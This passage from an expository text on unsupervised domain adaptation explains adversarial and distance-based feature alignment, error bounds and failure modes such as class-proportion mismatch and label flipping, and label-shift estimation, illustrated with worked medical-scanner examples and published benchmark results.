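- The feature extractor $\phi$ converts each case into features.
- The label predictor $g$ predicts the class from the features. Training adjusts it to lower the loss on source labels.
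- The domain classifier $q$ predicts from the same features whether a case comes from the source or the target. Training adjusts it to lower its own loss, $L_{\text{domain}}$.

Training adjusts the feature extractor to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. The full objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\ \max_{q}\ \big[L_{\text{label}}(g,\phi) - \beta\,L_{\text{domain}}(q,\phi)\big]$$

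Neural network training normally lowers each loss by following its gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Lowering the domain loss this way would make the features of the two domains more different. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) avoids this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\beta$ on the way back, so the same update that improves the domain classifier also changes the features to make its task harder. After training, the label predictor can be used on target cases without the domain classifier.

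DANN passes both domains through the same feature extractor, so with only one reading per scan it couldn't correct for the new scanner. A reading of 1.5 may come from an ill patient on the old scanner or a healthy patient on the new one. But suppose each scan also records a blank area, which reads 0 on the old scanner and 3 on the new one. Let $X_1$ be the patient's reading, $X_2$ the blank reading, and $\phi(X) = X_1 - cX_2$, where $c$ is learned in training.

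The source labels can't determine $c$, because $X_2$ is always 0 in the source and every value of $c$ gives the same predictions there. The domain classifier's error is 8 percent at $c=0$, but at $c=1$ the blank reading cancels the scanner's offset and the classifier does no better than chance. The adversarial objective therefore favors $c=1$, which lowers the target error from 50 to 2.3 percent. Importance weighting would not have helped, because no source scan has a blank reading of 3.

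In this example, any positive $\beta$ leads to the right answer because the two goals don't conflict, but usually they do. With $\beta = 0$ we get the source-only model, and with a very large $\beta$ the easiest solution is a useless representation that is the same for every case. The best value depends on the target error, so without target labels we have to choose $\beta$ indirectly. Sun and colleagues add that networks with such alignment losses take a lot of computation to train and can be sensitive to their starting values and other settings.

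### Other distances

The loss with weight $\beta$ can use many other distances. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) describes a common design in which methods differ in how they align the features and in whether the two domains share all, some or none of the feature extractor.

Optimal transport methods use the Wasserstein distance. Some also use the transport plan behind that distance to move each labeled source case to its place in the target distribution, then train on the moved cases. In the scanner example, the plan that minimizes squared distance moves every source reading up by 3, which is exactly the right correction.

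A moment alignment method from 2025 measures differences in means and covariances in a new way. Gharib, Hartmann and Klami (2025), in *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings*, combine the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each domain's features into one matrix:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

They then compare the two matrices by a distance that depends on ratios,

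$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_i (\log \rho_i)^2}$$

where the $\rho_i$ are the eigenvalues of $P_s^{-1}P_t$. For a single feature with mean 0, a rise in variance from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a distance of 0.49, and a rise from 1.00 to 1.01 gives 0.007. Deep CORAL would treat the two changes as equal, although the first doubles the variance and the second hardly matters.

Using a different distance doesn't remove the need for an assumption about target labels. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, every bound based on MMD or the Wasserstein distance contains a term that we cannot estimate without those labels. The bound of Gharib and colleagues includes a term for the difference between the two domains' labeling rules. They assume that this term is zero and warn that if it isn't, no alignment method will be enough on its own.

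### What makes the alignment right

Subtracting 3 did more than make the unlabeled readings look alike. Write $A(X)$ for the corrected target reading. In the scanner example,

$$P_t(A(X)\mid Y) = P_s(X\mid Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_t(Y) = P_s(Y)$$

Multiplying the two gives the same joint distribution of readings and classes in both domains. Every rule then has exactly the same error in the target as in the source, which is a stronger guarantee than the bound provides. Unlabeled data show only whether the overall distributions match, and the overall distribution is a sum over the classes:

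$$P_t(A(X)) = \sum_y P_t(Y=y)\,P_t(A(X)\mid Y=y)$$

Two sums can be equal even if their parts differ. Three features of the example ensured that the parts matched too.

The patients and their diseases were the same as before, and only the scanner's measurements changed. This change was also reversible. If the new scanner had recorded every value above 2 as 2, no correction could have separated the ill patients from half of the healthy ones. Alignment did not require covariate shift. A reading of 2 indicates illness on the old scanner and probably health on the new one, so $P(Y\mid X)$ had changed for the uncorrected reading.

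The class proportions were equal. The mean of the target readings depends on both the scanner and the share of patients who are ill. If 80 percent of the target patients were ill, the mean would be 3.6, and subtracting it would overcorrect by 0.6.

The transformation paired each class with itself. We considered only corrections that subtract a constant, and only one constant matches the means. A larger family may contain several transformations that align the data equally well, such as $3 - X$, which swaps the two classes. CORAL has a similar ambiguity, because we could insert any rotation between the two multiplications in step 3 and still obtain the target covariance. CORAL inserts none, which makes sense if each feature means the same thing in both domains.

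Judging whether these conditions hold requires knowledge of the application. They are plausible if a hospital replaces its scanner but still serves the same patients, and less plausible if the scans come from another hospital, where both the scanner and the patients may differ.

### Early gains

Ben-David and colleagues ran an early test of the theory in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They trained a program to label words by part of speech, using 100 labeled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and applied it to abstracts of biomedical papers. They compared three representations: the original 3 million yes-or-no features, a random projection that mixes these features into 200 numbers, and another 200 numbers produced by structural correspondence learning. This last method describes each feature by how often it occurs with certain "pivot" features that are common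 in both kinds of text.

| Representation | Training loss on source | Distance between domains (0 to 2) | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

The random projection aligned the domains almost as well as structural correspondence learning, but it lost so much information about the words that its target error was more than twice that of the original features. Structural correspondence learning had the lowest target error because it combined a small distance between the domains with a low source loss, as the bound would suggest. These results illustrate the trade-off between aligning the domains and keeping information needed for prediction, but three representations on one task are little evidence for the theory.

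Later tests mainly used image recognition. Ganin and colleagues reported considerable improvements over earlier methods on datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, and on Office-31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of office objects, taken from Amazon or with a webcam or digital SLR camera. Zhao and colleagues note that the same approach reportedly failed with handwritten digits as the source and house numbers as the target. When Sun and colleagues applied CORAL to the features of a pretrained network, it performed better than or comparably to more complex deep methods.

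### Results from 2025

Gharib and colleagues reran several older methods alongside their own, which gives a fairer comparison than numbers from separate papers. All methods used the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large image collection, and the same loss except for the distance. The source-only model had no alignment term.

The Office-31 results cover five pairings of source and target, averaged over three runs. The VisDA-2017 results are averaged over ten runs, with synthetic images of 3D objects as the source and objects cropped from YouTube videos as the target. DDC in the table is a 2014 method that matches only means.

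| Method | Matches | Accuracy on Office-31 | Accuracy on VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | nothing | 71.2% | 34.5% |
| DDC | means | 75.8% | 52.6% |
| Deep CORAL | covariances | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| Gharib and colleagues | means and covariances | 78.9% | 74.8% |

On VisDA-2017, alignment roughly doubled the accuracy of the source-only model. This is strong evidence that it helps on that problem, where the images are rendered very differently but show the same kinds of objects. The evidence for the new distance itself is weaker, because its accuracy differs from the best older method's 73.6 percent by only about one point, which is less than the reported variation between runs.

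The gains on Office-31 were smaller and less consistent. With Amazon photographs as the source and webcam photographs as the target, accuracy rose from 69.8 percent without alignment to 79.7 percent with Deep CORAL and 84.6 percent with the new method. With SLR photographs as the source and webcam photographs as the target, Deep CORAL lowered accuracy from 95.0 percent without alignment to 86.7 percent.

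For VisDA-2017, Gharib and colleagues used a separate validation domain of ordinary photographs to choose settings such as the weight on alignment. They did not use the target domain in this step, but someone with only synthetic images and unlabeled video frames would not have such a validation domain. They also acknowledge that the best current systems are clearly more accurate because of larger networks and additional techniques.

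Another of their experiments nearly meets the conditions of the scanner example. The model had to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The source was clean images of handwritten digits, and the target was other images from the same collection with artificial noise added. Only the measurement had changed, and the mix of digits should have been nearly the same in both domains. The reconstruction error fell from 0.094 without alignment to 0.061 with the new distance. On images of clothing, it fell from 0.159 to 0.050.

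When the proportions differ, it may help to align parts of the data separately. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to counting people in photographs. If the target photographs are more crowded than the source photographs, aligning all features together can erase the difference in density that the model has to measure. Their method instead aligns crowded areas with crowded areas and background with background. Because the target photographs have no labels, the method has to use the model's own predictions to tell crowded areas from background.

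They also tested a version that uses no target images and instead encourages consistent features across altered copies of the source photographs. When they added it to an existing method, MPCount, the mean absolute error under a shift in both weather and crowd density fell from 216.3 to 90.5 people per image. This supports comparing like with like, but because it was a test of domain generalization, it doesn't show how much unlabeled target images would add.

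## How alignment can match the wrong classes

In the scanner example, the classes were equally common in both hospitals, and the correction matched each class with itself and kept all the information needed for the diagnosis. Alignment methods don't check any of these conditions. If one fails, many or even all target predictions can be wrong even when the source error and the distance between the domains are both zero.

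### Unequal class proportions

Suppose the target hospital uses the same scanner as the source hospital but is a referral center where 90 percent of patients are ill. As before, half of the source patients are ill, and readings average $-1$ for healthy patients and $+1$ for ill ones. The source-only model, which predicts "ill" for readings above 0, needs no correction here and has an error rate of 2.3 percent at both hospitals.

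But the average reading is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in the target and 0 in the source. Matching the means subtracts 0.8 from every target reading, which moves the ill patients to an average of 0.2 and the healthy ones to $-1.8$. About 34 percent of the ill patients now fall below 0, and the target error rises to 31 percent. Also matching the variances, as CORAL does, would stretch the readings around their new mean of 0 without moving any across 0, so the error would stay the same.

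Matching the distributions more closely makes the predictions worse. If we replace each target reading with the source reading of the same rank, so that the target median becomes the source median, the two distributions become identical. But half of the source readings lie above 0, so the model now predicts "ill" for only half of the target patients.

| Adjustment of target readings | Predicted ill in source | Predicted ill in target | Target error | Source error plus target error |
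|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Means matched | 50% | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| Distributions matched | 50% | 50% | 40% | 42% |

### A limit on the combined error

No choice of representation avoids this problem. If $\phi(X)$ has the same distribution in both domains, so does any prediction based on it, and the model predicts "ill" for the same share $p$ of patients in each. The share of patients who are actually ill can differ from $p$ only because of wrong predictions, so the error in each domain is at least the difference between the two shares. Adding the two errors gives

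$$R_s(h) + R_t(h) \;\ge\; \big|P_s(Y=1) - p\big| + \big|P_t(Y=1) - p\big| \;\ge\; \big|P_s(Y=1) - P_t(Y=1)\big|$$

With 50 percent of patients ill in one domain and 90 percent in the other, the source and target errors add up to at least 40 percentage points. Training keeps the source error low, so the target error makes up nearly all of this total.

If alignment is imperfect, the model can predict "ill" for different shares of patients in the two domains, and the limit falls by the difference between those shares. Matching the means leaves a difference of 9 points, which lowers the limit to 31 points, and the actual sum is 33 points.

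Zhao and colleagues proved an information-theoretic version, which uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. Toss a fair coin to choose between two distributions and draw one case from the chosen one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average number of bits that the case reveals about the toss, and the distance $d_{\text{JS}}$ is its square root. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The theorem is

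$$R_s(h) + R_t(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}\big(P_s(Y), P_t(Y)\big) - d_{\text{JS}}\big(P_s(\phi(X)), P_t(\phi(X))\big)\Big)^2$$

The theorem assumes two classes, labels that are a fixed function of the covariates in each domain, and a single final predictor that takes only the representation as input. It gives no limit unless the class proportions differ between domains by at least as much as the representations do, measured by this distance.

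The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between the source and target class proportions by the sum of three distances: from the true source labels to the source predictions, from the source predictions to the target predictions, and from the target predictions to the true target labels. The first and third are at most $\sqrt{R_s}$ and $\sqrt{R_t}$, respectively. The second is at most the distance between the representations, because a predictor cannot add information about the domain.

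When 50 percent are ill in one domain and 90 percent in the other, the divergence between the class proportions is about 0.15 bits, so under perfect alignment the theorem guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 7 points. The simpler argument gives a much stronger result here. But the theorem shows that alignment and accuracy conflict whenever class proportions differ, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to methods that transform the two domains separately, including the mean correction and the matching by rank.

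Despite both limits, alignment can still be better than doing nothing. Suppose the referral center also had a scanner that subtracts 3 from every reading. The source-only model would then predict "healthy" for nearly everyone and be wrong 90 percent of the time. Matching the means would reduce the error to 31 percent by correcting for the scanner, although it would also overcorrect because of the different mix of patients.

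### Target accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this conflict in real images. They trained the adversarial network DANN on three digit datasets, MNIST (handwritten), USPS (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers). The digits occur in different proportions in each dataset. In all four source-target pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

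This is what the theory would predict if the network first removes harmless differences between the collections and then starts to remove differences caused by the class proportions. Overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve, though. Two further tests help a little to distinguish these explanations. In one, they removed 70 percent of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, which cut these digits from about half of the source to about a quarter, and used all of USPS as the target. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones and again removed 70 percent of the source zeros. The decline was stronger in these tests, where the class proportions differed more. None of the pairings had equal proportions, which would have been the natural control.

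*Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve, 2020) reports that training an invariant feature extractor for too long hurts performance on the target. Stopping when target accuracy peaks would avoid this, but finding the peak requires target labels.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) ran a more controlled experiment in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They used MNIST as both source and target and removed progressively more digit classes from the target. A source-only model should do well here because the source contains everything that occurs in the target, but DANN got steadily worse as classes were removed. The lower limit on combined error explains why. With several classes, this limit is half the sum of the absolute differences between the source and target class proportions, so removing three of ten equally common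 digits gives a perfectly aligned model a combined error of at least 30 points.

With MNIST-M as the target, which overlays the digits on color photographs, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were missing it eventually did no better than the source-only model. Johansson and colleagues then kept DANN's features fixed and refitted only the final predictor, using target labels. The refitted models were almost as accurate as models trained entirely on labeled target data. So the features still contained most of the information needed to recognize the digits, and much of the lost accuracy seems to have come from a final predictor that matched target features to the wrong digits.

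### Relaxed alignment

One reply is to require less than identical distributions. In 2019, Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed a relaxed form of alignment that only limits the density ratio of the representation:

$$\frac{P_t(\phi(X)=z)}{P_s(\phi(X)=z)} \le B \qquad \text{for every } z$$

When $B=1$, this is ordinary alignment. A larger $B$ lets the target concentrate in some parts of the source distribution and leave others nearly empty, as when some digits are missing from the target. If $P(Y\mid\phi(X))$ is also the same in both domains, the target error is at most $B$ times the source error.

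At the referral center, ill patients are $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times as common as in the source, and healthy ones are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ times as common. The density ratio of the original readings therefore never exceeds 1.8. With $B=1.8$, the method can leave the readings unchanged and keep the 2.3 percent error.

But users have to choose $B$ without knowing the target's class proportions. With $B=1.5$, a model that predicts "ill" for half of the source patients can predict it for at most 75 percent of the target patients. If 90 percent of the target patients are ill, the model gets at least 15 percent of them all wrong. A large $B$ can also lead to bad matches. If a disease affects 1 percent of source patients and might affect 20 percent of target patients, $B$ has to be 20, and the method may then map the whole target onto a twentieth of the source distribution.

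Relaxed alignment also does not determine which class is which. Suppose we reverse the sign of every target reading at the referral center. The ill patients then average $-1$ and the healthy ones $+1$, and the density ratio still never exceeds 1.8. The reversed readings also meet the requirement, but the model misclassifies 97.7 percent of the patients. Correcting for the class proportions first, or aligning each class separately, requires assumptions about the distribution of the covariates given the class.

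### Label flipping

This reversal can also occur when the class proportions are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single covariate, which is uniform between $-1$ and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. Class 1 lies above $-1/2$ in the source and below $3/2$ in the target. Half of the cases in each domain are in class 1, and the rule "predict class 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" classifies every case in both domains correctly.

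Now take the representation

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0\end{cases}$$

It moves both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, where they have exactly the same uniform distribution. For example, the source case $-0.2$ and the target case $1.8$ both move to $0.8$. The source case is in class 1 and the target case is in class 0. The same conflict occurs everywhere in the interval, because class 1 now lies above $1/2$ in the source and below $1/2$ in the target. Whatever a rule predicts at a given point, it is wrong in exactly one of the domains, so

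$$R_s(g\circ\phi) + R_t(g\circ\phi) = 1 \qquad \text{for every rule } g$$

A rule that fits the source perfectly therefore misclassifies every target case. A source-only model that predicts class 1 for everything above $-1/2$ would have classified half of them correctly.

The bound behind alignment, $R_t \le R_s + d_\phi + \lambda^*_\phi$, still holds. The first two terms are zero, but the joint error $\lambda^*_\phi$ has risen from 0 to 1 because the transformation maps $-0.2$ and $1.8$ to the same number, and no single rule can be right about both. Johansson and colleagues point out that the trade-off is general. Fixing a representation leaves fewer rules available than varying $\phi$ and $g$ together, so the divergence cannot increase and the joint error cannot decrease.

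Training doesn't detect the rise in joint error because measuring it requires target labels. If we replace $x-1$ by $2-x$ for the target cases, they also become uniform between 0 and 1, but class 1 now lies above $1/2$ in both domains and the target error is zero. Both transformations have zero source error and zero distance between the domains, so we can't choose between them using the training data, and more data wouldn't help.

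Zhao and colleagues offer another upper bound, which replaces the joint error with a term for the disagreement between the labeling functions $f_s$ and $f_t$ of the two domains:

$$R_t(h) \le R_s(h) + d + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_s|f_s(X)-f_t(X)|,\; \mathbb{E}_t|f_s(X)-f_t(X)|\big\}$$

where $d$ is a slightly different divergence. This bound is easier to interpret, since the last term doesn't depend on which rules are available and is zero under covariate shift. Applied to the transformed data in the example, however, the last term is 1. We still need target labels to compute it.

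Wu and colleagues turned these examples into a general definition. A feature $f(X)$ is label-flipping if, for at least one class $y$,

$$\rho_s\big(f(X), \mathbf{1}[Y=y]\big)\cdot\rho_t\big(f(X), \mathbf{1}[Y=y]\big) < 0$$

where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_t$ are the correlations in source and target. In the interval example, the correlation between $\phi(X)$ and class 1 is about 0.87 in the source and $-0.87$ in the target.

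An alignment method can favor a feature whose relationship to the label reverses between source and target. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals, the source and the target, are ill, and a model can use one of two signs on a chest X-ray. One is a shadow on the lung, which appears in 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones at the source hospital. The target hospital's sharper machine shows it in 95 percent of ill patients and 25 percent of healthy ones. The other sign is a mark that portable X-ray machines print on the image. The source hospital uses portable machines mainly for patients too sick to move, so the mark appears for 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. The target hospital uses them for routine screening, and the mark appears for 20 percent of ill patients and 80 percent of healthy ones.

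| Sign | Source error | Share of source images | Share of target images | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 10% | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Printed mark | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

A source-only model uses the shadow and has a target error of 15 percent. An alignment method with a high enough weight on the distance between the domains uses the mark, because the mark is equally common in both hospitals. This method is wrong 80 percent of the time. The shadow is the better sign in both hospitals, but it looks less invariant because the new machine shows more of it.

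Comparing several features at once can sometimes reveal the flip. Suppose that at both hospitals, 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones have a cough, and that the cough and the mark are independent within each class. Then 37 percent of patients in the source have both the cough and the mark, compared with 13 percent in the target. The mark looks aligned on its own, but its relation to the cough has changed, and we can see this without target labels.

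Wu and colleagues build on this idea with JointDIP, which aligns the learned features together with conditionally invariant components such as the cough. They prove that it reduces the possibility of label flipping under certain structural causal models. But it relies on first finding conditionally invariant components that help predict the class. They find these by comparing several labeled sources, and a feature that is stable across the sources may still change in the target.

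### Information lost in alignment

Alignment can also fail by removing information needed for prediction. Suppose the energy company in the heating example had recorded each house's region as well as its size, and that large houses are equally common in source and target. The response given size and region is the same in both domains, so a source-only model that uses both covariates works well. It is wrong 19 percent of the time among large houses in the target.

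Alignment can discard the region because it helps to tell the domains apart. In the source, 90 percent of large houses are in cold regions, compared with only 10 percent in the target. House size alone is perfectly aligned, but a model that uses only size, without the regional data the company had collected and needed, is again wrong about 73 percent of the large houses in the target.

Johansson and colleagues explain how this happens in general. A representation is invertible if we can recover the covariates from it. If it isn't, several covariate values share the same $\phi(x)=z$, and the response given $z$ is a weighted average over all of them:

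$$P_t(Y\mid z) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} P_t(x)\,P(Y\mid x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} P_t(x)}$$

The source formula is the same, but with $P_s(x)$ as the weights. Different weights can produce different averages even if $P(Y\mid x)$ is identical in both domains. Covariate shift is guaranteed to carry over to the representation for every pair of covariate distributions only if $\phi$ is invertible.

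In their example, the horizontal position $x_1$ and the height $x_2$ are each uniform between $-1$ and 1 in both domains. The source cases lie in the upper left and lower right quarters of the square, the target cases lie in the upper right and lower left, and a case is in class 1 when $x_2$ is above 0. If the representation may keep only one covariate, either choice gives perfect alignment. Either also gives zero source error, because in the source $x_2$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is negative. Keeping $x_2$ makes every target prediction right, but keeping $x_1$ makes every one wrong, because the method learns from the source that cases on the left are in class 1.

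The method can miss a perfect aligned representation even though one exists in this example. Johansson and colleagues stress that no other method could do better, because the source and target share no covariate values and nothing in the data favors $x_2$. If the target were labeled differently, $x_1$ would be the right choice. Keeping $x_1$ also flips the labels, but lost information can do harm without reversing the sign of a relation. In the heating example, large houses have higher bills in both regions, and the only question is how strong the relation to the domain's average bill is.

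### A bound based on overlap

Johansson and colleagues propose a bound that includes this loss explicitly. It also drops the requirement of equal distributions. A predictor can be accurate wherever the source has enough cases, even if the target has more or fewer of them there, so they penalize only the places where the source is too thin. Assuming covariate shift for the original covariates, and counting wrong predictions as the loss,

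$$R_t(g\circ\phi) \le \mathbb{E}_s\big[w_\varepsilon(\phi(X))\,\mathbf{1}[g(\phi(X))\neq Y]\big] + d_\varepsilon + \eta_\phi$$

The weight $w_\varepsilon$ equals the density ratio of the representation where the source density is at least $\varepsilon$, and 1 elsewhere. The term $d_\varepsilon$ adds up how far the target density exceeds the source density where the source density is below $\varepsilon$. Unlabeled target data and labeled source data are enough to estimate both.

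In the earlier example of overexposed scans, which made up a tenth of the target but never occurred in the source, the first term is 22.5 percent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d_\varepsilon$ is 10 percent. Using the original covariates loses no information, so the bound is 32.5 percent, which equals the worst case.

The last term, $\eta_\phi$, is the excess target information loss:

$$\eta_\phi = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_t}\big[P_t(Y\neq g(z)\mid z) - P_s(Y\neq g(z)\mid z)\big]$$

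This term measures how much more often the predictor is wrong in the target than in the source at the same value of the representation, because the response there differs between the domains. For large houses in the heating example, the error is 73 percent in the target and 17 percent in the source, so leaving the region out of the representation adds 56 percentage points. The term is zero if $\phi$ is invertible. Otherwise, we need target labels to calculate it.

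Measuring overlap can change which problem looks harder. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem in which the source covers the entire target with one in which part of the target has no source cases. Maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance, is larger in the first problem, even though a learner with enough data can solve only that one. Their overlap term is 0 in the first problem and 0.33 in the second, for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. This is a good argument against trying to remove every difference in density.

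To limit the information loss, they suggest training the network to reconstruct each input from its representation, which encourages $\phi$ to be nearly invertible. They conjecture, but don't prove, that less invertible representations lose more information under suitable smoothness conditions. Invertibility also conflicts with the purpose of alignment, because an invertible representation cannot create overlap between domains where there was none. To create overlap, the network has to discard some differences between the domains, and the source labels aren't always enough to determine which ones are safe to discard.

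Discarding information about the inputs sometimes works. MNIST-M's full-color images never occur in MNIST, so the two datasets' original covariates don't overlap. Yet Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which target accuracy rose from above 55 percent when models trained on source data alone to above 80 percent when they also used unlabeled target images. Models trained with target labels reached above 95 percent. The photographs behind the digits are irrelevant to the task, so discarding them does little harm.

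### A group missing from the source

When the source lacks an entire group, class proportions, flipping and lost information can all contribute to matching the wrong classes. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study this problem with the Waterbirds dataset, which has 11,788 images of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. They remove all 1,832 images of water birds on water from the source and keep them in the target. The source still contains both kinds of birds and both backgrounds, but all its birds on water are land birds.

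An adversarial method is trained to give each target image features that also occur in the source. For a water bird on water, the closest source images may well be land birds on water, and the method then merges the two groups. The final predictor has learned to label these shared features "land bird". Ying and colleagues call this "collapse". Their explanation is plausible, but their main experiments don't include an adversarial method, so they don't show how often collapse happens.

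The limit on combined error applies here too. In one of the paper's simulations, the three source groups are equally common, and so are the four target groups. The positive class makes up a third of the source and half of the target, so a perfectly aligned model has a combined error of at least about 17 percentage points.

Their alternative uses the background, which they assume is recorded for every image in both domains. They also assume that images of a given bird type on a given background have the same distribution in source and target. The target's water images are then a mixture of land birds, whose appearance we know from the source, and water birds, whose appearance we don't. If a share $b$ of these images are land birds, then

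$$P_t(\text{water bird}\mid x, \text{water}) = 1 - \frac{b\,P_s(x\mid \text{land bird, water})}{P_t(x\mid\text{water})}$$

Suppose $b$ is 60 percent, and a certain kind of image makes up 2 percent of the source's images of land birds on water but 6 percent of the target's water images. Land birds can account for only $0.6\times 2 = 1.2$ of those 6 percentage points. The other 4.8 must be water birds, so an image of this kind has an 80 percent chance of showing a water bird, even though the source has no labeled example of one.

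To find $b$, we need a kind of image that occurs for land birds on water but never for water birds on water. If such images make up 10 percent of the source's land birds on water and 6 percent of the target's water images, $b$ must be 60 percent. We can't confirm from unlabeled data that water birds on water never produce such images. If they do, the estimate of $b$ is too high and the method misses some water birds.

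Ying and colleagues tested the method on features from two pretrained image networks, comparing it with a source-only model and a correction for class proportions that ignores the background. Their method was the most accurate in most settings, especially when the source contained many land birds on water. It could be less accurate than both alternatives when either group of birds on land was very small in the source or the target. The method also requires knowing which group is missing, and it doesn't cover a target with a background that the source lacks, such as birds against the sky.

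## When the covariates given the class stay the same

Alignment can pair ill patients with healthy ones because it compares whole domains rather than individual classes. Comparing ill patients only with ill patients would avoid this, but the target cases have no labels. The simplest assumption that overcomes this problem is label shift, under which $P(X\mid Y)$ is the same in both domains and only the class proportions differ.

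The assumption suits problems in which the class causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 percent of patients. The detector hasn't changed, and pneumonia presumably looks the same on an X-ray in winter, so more patients must have it. The true rate may well be above 5 percent, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify unclear cases as negative. Label shift also arises when somebody trains a model on equal numbers of each class and then uses it where some classes are much rarer.

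### Estimating the class proportions

To estimate the true rate, we need to know how often the classifier is wrong about each class. Suppose it flags 90 percent of positive cases and 20 percent of negative ones in held-out source data. Its output depends only on the covariates, so under label shift both rates also hold in the target. If it flags 34 percent of the target cases, the share $q$ of positives must satisfy

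$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.34, \qquad \text{so} \quad q = 0.2$$

If half of the source cases are positive, each positive source case gets a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and each negative one a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$.

The same calculation works for any number of classes. The confusion matrix $C$ records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source, and $\mu$ lists the share of target cases that receive each prediction. The class weights $w_y = P_t(Y=y)/P_s(Y=y)$ are then the solution of $\mu = Cw$. In the example,

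$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 \\ 1.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

We can retrain the model on source cases weighted by these values. If the model's source probabilities are accurate, we can instead multiply each case's odds of being positive by $0.4/1.6 = 0.25$. A case with a 60 percent chance of being positive in the source has odds of 1.5, which become 0.375, or a 27 percent chance. Estimating the weights is much easier than estimating a density ratio for images, because there is only one weight per class, however many covariates there are.

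Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that $C$ is invertible. With two classes, $C$ is invertible whenever the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 target cases, the sampling error in the flagged share gives $q$ a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but this would rise to about 16 points if the classifier flagged 55 percent of positives and 45 percent of negatives. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues shrinks as the samples grow, but it grows without limit as the classifier becomes unable to tell two classes apart.

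*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward 1 (no shift), which keeps small samples from producing extreme weights. The other is a maximum likelihood method. It starts from the source class proportions, uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's predicted probabilities for each target case, averages them to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing. This method treats the model's outputs as the true source probabilities, so a badly calibrated model can bias the result.

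### When the false-positive rate changes

Now suppose that the target hospital's machine produces more artifacts, so the classifier flags 30 percent of its negative cases instead of 20. The true share of positives is still 20 percent. The classifier flags $0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.3 = 42$ percent of the target cases, and solving the equation with the source rates gives

$$q = \frac{0.42 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

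The flagged share doesn't reveal the problem, because a target with 31 percent positives and the old false-positive rate would give the same share. We would also expect the classifier to be wrong on 17 percent of target cases, but the actual rate is 26 percent.

The method can even detect a shift in class proportions when there is none. If half of the target cases are positive, as in the source, the classifier flags 60 percent of all target cases, and the method estimates that 57 percent are positive. Label shift rules out only flagged shares below 20 percent or above 90 percent. Lipton and colleagues also propose testing for changed class proportions by comparing the classifier's predictions in the two domains. This test can also mistake a higher false-positive rate for a change in class proportions, because both change the predictions.

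### Label shift in a representation

A new scanner or stain changes what images of each class look like, so label shift between hospitals is rarely plausible for the raw covariates. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, therefore require it only of a representation:

$$P_s(\phi(X)\mid Y=y) = P_t(\phi(X)\mid Y=y) \qquad \text{for every class } y$$

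This condition is called generalized label shift. A constant representation satisfies it trivially, so $\phi$ must also be useful for prediction. If the covariates determine the class, the output of a perfect classifier also satisfies the condition, since all cases of a class get the same output. Ordinary alignment rules out that classifier whenever the class proportions differ between domains.

Alignment then needs a different objective. Instead of matching the target features to the source features as they are, the method first reweights the source to the target's class proportions:

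$$P_t(\phi(X)) = \sum_y w_y\, P_s(\phi(X),\, Y=y)$$

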